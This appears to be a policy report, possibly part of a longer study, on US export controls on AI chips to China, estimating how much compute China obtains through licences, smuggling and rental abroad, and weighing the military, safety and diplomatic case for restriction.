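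China also dominates the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets for missiles, aircraft and drones. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) notes that US officials complained in September that Chinese deliveries had fallen short of Beijing's promises. A government that controls such a material can slow deliveries without announcing a ban, and the buyer may struggle to prove the delay is deliberate.

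On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted with the new rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and China's published account did not mention AI chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing should hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck the truce. Such controls would hurt American manufacturers, but they would also weaken the officials in Washington who want to sell China more chips.

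## How much restricted compute reaches China all the same?

Chinese companies can get American computing power by buying chips with Washington's permission, buying smuggled chips, or renting chips that stay abroad. Rental probably supplies the most, at around a million H100-equivalents, while smuggling supplies perhaps 660,000. Both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The licences the Trump administration has granted since December 2025 had supplied almost no computing power by July 2026.

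### Nearly 900,000 approvals and very few deliveries

The US government rarely publishes data on chip export licences. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published such data using his powers under the Export Control Reform Act. According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

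A few large companies account for more than half of the total. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia could sell about 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AMD could sell about 75,000 each to subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance, and 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) mentions a reported limit of 75,000 chips per customer. If that limit existed, it seems to have applied to each chipmaker separately, because Tencent and ByteDance were each cleared to buy about twice that number.

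An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approvals add up to roughly a million H100-equivalents. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China's total stock, including smuggled chips, was about two million at the end of 2025, so delivery of all the approved chips would have increased it by about half.

But the committee's data mark the large orders as "not shipped". Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, notes that Kessler did not rule out further approvals. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

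The lack of deliveries is poor evidence that American controls worked, since the US government had approved the sales. The conditions it attached may have deterred some buyers, but Beijing was also pressing Chinese companies to use domestic chips. The published data can't separate the two causes, and they end in May, so they leave out any later licences.

Chinese companies obtained far more compute through earlier lawful purchases, mostly of chips that Nvidia designed to stay just within the rules at the time. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts these purchases at about 460,000 H100-equivalents since 2020, with a likely range of 395,000 to 570,000. The range is narrow because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

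About 1.5 million H20s make up almost half of the 460,000 H100-equivalents. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk suggests it may outperform the H100 at inference. Armed forces mostly need compute for inference, so these chips could be much more useful to them than the total implies.

### What the smuggling estimates rest on

Smugglers usually order servers through a company outside China, and intermediaries pass them on to Chinese buyers. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can look for customers fairly openly. Researchers can therefore estimate the trade by counting either chips that went missing abroad or chips on sale in China.

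In an early estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, but estimates ranged from 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI uses evidence from both ends of the trade. For the end outside China, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Some of those allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But investigators have presumably missed other cases. Epoch's central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that they detect about a quarter of the trade.

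A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that guess. Suppose half of the alleged chips, about 140,000 H100-equivalents, reached China. The total would be 560,000 if investigators detected 25% of the trade, 1.4 million if they detected 10%, and 175,000 if they detected 80%. Epoch's full model gives very similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

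Epoch also estimated smuggling from the Chinese side, by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch assumed that dealers handle about four-fifths of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

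Combining the two, Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about as much compute as Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using at the time. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than half of the AI compute in China.

ChinaTalk estimates 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This estimate is only partly independent of Epoch's, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single prosecution became public.

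Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch's figures for other diverted servers imply a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so the $3.2 billion gap could represent roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a third port.

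### Alleged and proven smuggling

Nearly half of the compute in Epoch's list of alleged diversions comes from one case that is still before the courts. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* (26 November 2026) says one of the three co-founded the company and mentions no convictions.

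The indictment alleges that the defendants arranged sales to a company that could not store or use so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. But the indictment states outright only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. At Epoch's conversion rate, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch trusts an indictment more than a press report and assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

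The amounts in completed cases are much smaller. In one that ended in a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Cases take years to go through court, so these small amounts are weak evidence about the size of the trade, but they do mean that the estimates rest almost entirely on unproven allegations.

Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of cases, including one in which the US government had until June to decide whether to charge three people. Singapore has arrested nine people over chips bound for China, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The site also relays a report that the developer DeepSeek trained models on thousands of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips smuggled from data centres in South-East Asia.

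### Megaspeed

Smuggling is hard to distinguish from rental in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once part of a Chinese games business. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed servers equivalent to only about 86,000. If the other 50,000 GPUs went to China, they would add about 111,000 H100-equivalents to the total. They could also have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued, and Epoch's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them reaching China.

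The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

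On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, and it will normally refuse them one. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. One of the seven is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

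US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and the American broadcaster NPR could not verify it, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The allegation helps explain the timing of the November rule, because concerns about rented chips grew after Jensen Huang resigned over his ties to the executive, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on the day the US blacklisted Megaspeed.

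The blacklisting probably changed little, because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that it would barely affect the company's access to Nvidia chips, because BIS left out a designation that extends the blacklist to goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. But other rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. That seems right for the most powerful chips, though weaker ones could still reach Megaspeed.

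### Why enforcement is slow

More than two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the blacklisting, and Republican senator Pete Ricketts publicly demanded an explanation. One likely reason is a lack of staff and money. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) cites government audits that found BIS already overstretched by hardware exports alone. According to Govly's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), a senior BIS official testified at a hearing in February that the agency needed more funding. Agencies usually say this, but the November rule has since increased BIS's workload by adding licences for five countries and checks on data-centre customers.

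BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026. Staff shortages don't fully explain this, because adding a company takes much less work than tracing 50,000 chips. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington had held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. The gap in listings coincided with a trade truce with China, so the government may have preferred not to provoke Beijing.

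Outsiders can detect some of the smuggling in trade data. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used such data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only $13.4 million in total, about half a per cent of the sum in the Super Micro case.

BIS also depends on other governments because the chips usually leave from their ports. Malaysia has required a permit for the onward shipment of advanced American chips since July 2025. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing those figures could reveal chips that a company had imported but never switched on.

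### Renting in South-East Asia

Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, and before November 2026 companies understood it to be legal. Operators in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia bought Nvidia chips for their own data centres and leased them to Chinese developers, often for years. When the training data was too large or sensitive to send over a network, the developers' engineers could carry it there. Asia Times recounts a Wall Street Journal report of four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data.

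Some of the deals are large. ByteDance has leased H100s in Malaysia from an operator called Aolani since February 2025, and the two companies later planned a cluster of about 36,000 Blackwell B200s there. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had no objection. The cluster would provide 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger. Tan lists a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company, and a deal in which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, leased 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia.

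Alibaba and ByteDance were increasingly training their best models in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented compute for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay matters mostly between the chips in a cluster, which sit in the same building. A more plausible limit is that the chips are scattered over many sites, so a developer can't combine them all for one training run.

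Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would say. BIS gave no figure either when it issued the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

King therefore tries to set upper and lower limits. The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Leaving out sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips brings this down to about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that leading American developers use leaves about 11 million, and further deductions leave 9 million. Chinese companies could rent that much only by outbidding every other customer in the world. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from deals that journalists and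 companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit.

ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk adds up plausible sizes for known clusters, then raises the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

ChinaTalk also tried to check its estimate of China's total compute, including domestic chips, by estimating how much compute the country's AI services need. Both methods gave almost exactly the same figure, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But the second method assumes that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. Assuming 10% instead doubles the result to 5.6 million, and assuming 30% lowers it to 1.9 million. The agreement therefore does little to confirm the figure for rented compute.

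All of these estimates predate the November rule. Many Chinese customers in the region have five- to seven-year contracts, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants to operators that already serve them.

### The routes side by side

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range or main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases since 2020, before the H200 licences (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
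| H200 and MI325X licences, December 2025 to May 2026 (Reuters) | About 1 million approved | Very few delivered by July 2026; no published total |
| Smuggling to the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Smuggling to the end of 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Remote rental (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Remote rental (King) | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000–9 million |

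Adding the rows together would be misleading. A Chinese company keeps a smuggled chip for as long as it works, but loses access to a rented one when the contract ends or the operator cuts the company off. Some chips may also be counted twice. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs were in an unlisted data centre serving Chinese customers, they would belong under rental, not smuggling.

Only a tiny part of this compute can be tied to military users. The largest number is in the licence data, where Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD account for 272,000 approved chips, or 31% of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. McGuire called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. The department replied that its January 2026 rule had added significant security requirements. But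 the chips have been approved, not necessarily delivered, and the four companies have huge civilian businesses, so even a delivered chip might never do military work.

The evidence about smuggled chips is more direct but covers very few chips. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. On rented compute, Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services. This doesn't establish that they got it or that any of them was military.

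A large share of the restricted compute could be going to China's military unnoticed, since ChinaTalk notes that military use of AI in China leaves "essentially no public trace". Even a small share could matter. A thousand H100s are enough for most military uses short of training a frontier model, and that is about 0.15% of Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute.

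## Does restricting access make anyone safer?

The US government restricts China's access to compute mainly to slow the PLA. Supporters of the policy also expect it to make AI development safer, limit misuse and strengthen Washington in negotiations. These claims should be tested separately, because a policy could set Chinese AI companies back a year while hardly affecting the PLA.

### The case for restriction

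The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the controls by arguing that AI that Chinese companies train on advanced chips could give China's military better weapons. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, set a broader goal in 2022 when he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and other basic technologies.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that chip controls can improve security even if they don't stop every chip. GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train, and the paper cites forecasts that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. China can match American clusters of 100,000 chips by combining smuggled chips, weaker chips designed for its market and chips it makes itself. Those sources won't provide millions of chips for one model, so the controls should have more effect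 each year.

Other supporters want the lead for safety reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a year or two would give American developers time to make a dangerous system safe, while a lead of a month or two would force them to rush. BIS justified the November 2026 rule partly by the risk that rented compute would help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described another use for export limits in 2025, calling those on Nvidia's H20 a negotiating chip in trade talks with China.

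### The case against

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known opponent of the controls. He says they forced his company to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. American chipmakers pay for research out of such revenue, so losing it could eventually weaken the American lead. Huang also argues that China should stay reliant on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said similarly in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American products.

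Opponents also expect the controls to speed up Chinese chip-making. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes the economist Haishi Li, who calls the policy "great news" for Chinese chipmakers because they now have the whole home market. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) explains that Dutch and Japanese makers of chip-making machines object to limits on servicing the machines they have already sold. They argue that if the foreign engineers left, Chinese engineers would learn by taking over the work, and nobody outside China would see what the factories could do.

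China's commerce ministry has long complained that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back ordinary companies. Tencent, best known for its chat app and games, is a plausible example. Its president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Huang told CNN in 2025 that the military gain would be small because the PLA would not rely on American chips that Washington could cut off.

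Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raised a further objection in 2025, arguing that China has less to lose from a war in Taiwan if it is cut off from the island's best chips.

### What Chinese companies reported in November 2026

The new rule had effects within days. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. At least two suppliers of Nvidia servers stopped deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Lau told investors that Tencent might need longer to develop a future version of its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres.

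Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of the documents its chatbot will read because it is giving priority to training. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP in *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the chip rules and American developers' measures against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. But Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, said companies building applications had barely noticed. Few of them train their own models, and those that do can manage with weaker chips.

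The shortage began well before the rule. The Chinese developer Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July, shortly after it released its flagship model, and limited usage again in October. Wu said in September that the industry's demand far outpaced supply, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked compute. Earlier controls may well have caused much of this, but limited chip production also constrains American companies, which face no controls.

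Beijing also caused part of the shortage. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times. For comparison, IFP had expected Chinese companies to be renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The rule may therefore matter more for the growth it prevents than for the compute it takes away.

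Some Chinese companies are now looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the Journal that this would be risky and that clusters large enough for training would be hard to find. Any company that succeeded would be capturing compute covertly, and American officials would know less about its work than when it rented under its own name in Malaysia.

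### How much can Chinese chips replace?

Chinese chipmakers are gaining customers. IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan.

| Maker | Share of chips shipped |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| Others | 19% |

The five Chinese makers in the table have a combined share of 47%, and the total Chinese share is probably higher, since IDC tracks six others. IDC had put the share of all Chinese makers at nearly 41% for 2025, according to Reuters' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

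These figures count chips, which is a poor measure of computing power because one B200 matches about 15 H20s. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Its growth rates imply that total shipments rose only about 5% in a year, while Nvidia's fell by more than 500,000. Chinese makers were therefore mostly replacing chips that Nvidia no longer supplied.

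It's less clear that the controls are making China produce more chips. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, already runs at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. More orders can't raise a full factory's output this year. They can raise profits and encourage investment, but any resulting increase in production would come later, and American controls on chip-making equipment hinder it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Pak that supply could start to catch up with demand in 2027, after four years of Chinese work on replacements for foreign tools.

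China has found ways to get more out of the equipment it has. SMIC prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. Goujon and colleagues cite press reports from early 2025 suggesting that the share of usable chips on SMIC's Huawei line had risen from 20% to 40% in a year, which would double the output from the same number of silicon wafers. Huawei also had time to stockpile foreign memory, because the press reported the planned US restrictions six months before they took effect in December 2024.

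Even so, replacing the rented compute will take a while. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. If each equals about half an H100, that is about 375,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a third of what Chinese companies were renting abroad. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese makers together will ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than double the 2025 total but only about 13% of the world market. The November rule may also reduce supply at first, because it makes foreign factories harder to use. Chinese chip designers are turning to domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

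It is hard to say how much of this China would have done anyway. Beijing made self-reliance in chips a priority years before the 2022 controls, and it now requires companies to seek approval before importing Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Journal that China's leaders had already decided they could not depend on democratic countries' technology. But a scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he saw the restrictions as a "window period" in which China could grow. They can both be right if Beijing had already chosen self-reliance and the controls persuaded reluctant companies to go along.

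### Training Qwen without Nvidia

Chinese developers already ran many finished models on domestic chips but preferred Nvidia's for training. On 19 November, Wu told investors that Alibaba was training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips from T-Head, its own design unit, as Global Times reported in *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). If Chinese chips can train models well, American controls will constrain Chinese developers much less.

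In Yicai's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026), Wu does not give the number of chips or say whether T-Head's would do all of the training. He says Alibaba's own chips will gradually take over training and inference. Reports disagree about when the most advanced of them, the J900, will enter mass production, with Global Times giving 2027 and Yicai giving 2028. Wu also had a commercial reason to promote the chips. According to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), he expects domestic compute to become the main driver of revenue growth for Alibaba's cloud business.

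DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to people who spoke to the Journal. A strong V5 trained mainly on those chips would be better evidence than an announcement, but it wouldn't prove that China could make enough of them for several developers at once.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It used an index that combines many benchmark results. Dotterrer's three-month figure for open-weight models is compatible with this estimate because it also includes American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama.

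Both figures predate the November rule and depend on tests that developers can prepare for. A model trained on another model's answers may also do better on familiar tests than on new problems. A constant lag in months can hide a growing difference in ability, because seven months covers more progress when progress is fast.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much delay a loss of compute should cause. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and that better algorithms triple what each operation achieves. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If one developer has a fraction *f* of another's effective compute, it reaches the same level later by

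delay in months = 12 × ln(1/*f*) / ln(15).

| Change in a developer's training compute | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Loses 30% once | 1.6 months |
| Loses half once | 3.1 months |
| Loses three-quarters once | 6.1 months |
| Grows fourfold instead of fivefold a year | About 1 month more every year |

An analyst estimated in The Straits Times that overseas data centres supplied about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Losing all of it would therefore delay the average Chinese developer by less than two months, though a start-up that trained entirely on rented chips would be delayed far longer. Slower growth in compute does less harm at first than losing existing compute, but the delay accumulates, which fits the CSIS argument that controls should be judged over many years.

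### Why the controls can't take all the credit

The measured lag reveals little about its cause. By the same formula, a lag of seven months corresponds to having about a fifth of the leader's effective compute, and Chinese companies might have had that little even without controls. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they have less to spend on chips. France's Mistral also fell behind the American leaders, although it could always buy Nvidia's best products.

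Money makes the controls look more effective than they are, while other factors hide some of their effect. Distillation lets a developer gain abilities without paying for all the training behind them. Smuggling and rental supplied compute the controls were supposed to deny. Efficient methods also help a developer with few chips, at least until its rivals copy them. Goujon and colleagues expected rivals to do so after DeepSeek offered a reasoning model in early 2025 at about 4% of the price of OpenAI's.

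DeepSeek has described limited access to GPUs as a serious obstacle. This is useful evidence, because a company that had just become famous for its efficiency had little reason to say that efficiency wasn't enough. But it doesn't establish how many months the shortage delayed the company.

Isolating the effect of restricting access would require comparing Chinese developers with otherwise identical ones that had unrestricted access to chips. No such developers exist, so the closest substitute is to compare Chinese companies that relied heavily on rented chips with those that didn't, before and after November 2026. Moonshot and MiniMax could represent the first group, and Baidu and Alibaba the second. If the rule matters, the first group's training runs should shrink more than the second group's, or the time between its models should grow more. Training compute would be a better measure than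 test scores, because distillation can raise scores directly.

American developers clamped down on distillation at about the same time as BIS issued its rule, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Separating the two effects therefore requires companies that rented a lot of compute but distilled little, or the reverse. Company size also complicates the comparison, because larger companies have more money to recover with. BIS's licensing decisions might offer a better comparison if it lets some foreign data centres keep their Chinese customers but refuses similar data centres. However, BIS won't choose between them at random. New models also take months to train, so a result before late 2027 seems unlikely.

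### Would the PLA notice?

A policy that slows the training of frontier models may have almost no effect on military inference. Running one AI agent constantly for each of the PLA's roughly two million active members would take about 67,000 H100s by the earlier arithmetic, or 3% of the compute in China at the end of 2025. Memory limits could multiply that number several times, but the PLA would still have enough even if controls had halved China's compute.

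The PLA would also be among the last to run short, because the state can requisition civilian property in an emergency. The shortage is already hurting DeepSeek's users and Moonshot's would-be subscribers. This supports the Chinese complaint about civilian harm, at least for AI developers and their customers. Huang's claim that the PLA avoids American chips is weaker, since researchers have found that Chinese institutes with defence industry ties bought small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips.

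Controls can still affect the quality of the PLA's models, because Chinese military software companies build on civilian ones. If DeepSeek's next model arrives three months late, the tools that depend on it will be late too. But the United States gains from this only if its own forces adopt new models quickly. A seven-month lead doesn't help an army that takes a year to approve software. The Modern War Institute reports that the Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release. It also cites the view that China's system of military-civil fusion is built for fast adoption.

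The effect could be larger in cyber operations, which benefit more from extra chips, and in the PLA if it someday runs many AI agents for each soldier. It should be smallest for drones, because controls on data-centre hardware mostly don't cover the chips that drones carry. The military case for denying access therefore rests mainly on predictions about how armed forces will fight in the 2030s.

### What a lead is good for

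A lead helps safety only if developers use it to slow down when they need to. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, so OpenAI still has to worry about Anthropic even though it is seven months ahead of DeepSeek. Many supporters of restrictions also want to use the lead to go faster. CSIS describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, will dominate for a century.

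If American developers paused, Chinese developers might take longer to catch up than the measured lag suggests, because they learn partly from American models and papers and would have less to copy. If they had plenty of chips, they could run their own experiments, and the pause would end sooner. This is a good reason for someone who wants a pause to support chip controls.

Controls can delay misuse, but they can't prevent it for long. Several Chinese developers release their models' weights, so criminals anywhere can eventually download a model about as capable as today's best models. Until then, defenders can use the better American models to find and fix software flaws. A few months to do this could be valuable to a bank or a power company, though the delay does little to stop attackers who already have access to an American model.

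Bargaining power is hard to combine with the other aims, because Washington has to relax a control to get something for it. Beijing must also want what is offered, and its refusal to let in 600,000 H200s suggests that it doesn't value those chips very highly. Washington might get more in return for access to Blackwell chips or rented compute, but that is the access supporters of denial most want to withhold.

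The opponents' hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent has a similar problem. Dependence gives Washington influence only if it can threaten to cut China off, and that threat is Beijing's main reason for wanting its own chips. Still, Triolo reports that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia even after four years of controls, so the influence has lasted longer than Huang's warnings might suggest. Huang's argument about revenue is weak while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it doesn't sell to China. Kuiken's commission was responding to the same scarcity in November when it recommended blocking any chip exports to China that would divert manufacturing capacity from the United States. Losing a $50 billion market would hurt American research much more if global demand fell.

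### The Taiwan objection

When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips freely, a war that destroyed its factories would have hurt both China and the United States. Thompson argues that if only American companies can buy them, the same war would hurt China less and set back the American AI industry. Chinese leaders who came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power might then see some advantage in attacking or blockading Taiwan.

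The November rule strengthens this argument a little. Chinese companies had a stake in TSMC's output as long as they rented Nvidia chips abroad, and the rule is meant to end most of those rentals.

But AI chips are only part of what Taiwan makes. China is more exposed than the United States to a shortage of semiconductors of all kinds, so a war would still do great damage to its factories and exports. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip industry, and its leaders have to weigh the risk of fighting the United States. There is no public evidence that export controls have changed their plans. The objection still deserves some weight, because the harm from a war over Taiwan would far exceed the benefit of a few months' lead in AI, and even a small increase in the chance of war could outweigh the benefits of the controls.

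## On what terms is compute shared with allies and partners?

Few countries other than the United States and China have enough AI compute to train a frontier model. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that all of Europe's large, publicly known AI data centres together have less computing power than Amazon's campus in Indiana. They know of no large AI cluster running in Australia, Italy or South Korea. A government without enough compute can rent it from American companies, persuade those companies to build data centres on its territory, buy chips for a national data centre, or pool resources with other countries.

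### How each option can fail

Renting compute is the fastest option, but the provider or its government can cut off access overnight. In March 2025, while pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to a service that supplied commercial satellite images, then restored it about a week later. That September, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some cloud storage and AI services after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Neither case involved a frontier model, but an army that plans operations with a rented model runs the same risk.

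A country that hosts a data centre can tax it, inspect it and require that certain data stay there, but it doesn't automatically control the models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model running in a local data centre falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. If the host seized the building in a crisis, it would get the chips, but the developer could stop the updates and might manage to delete the weights first.

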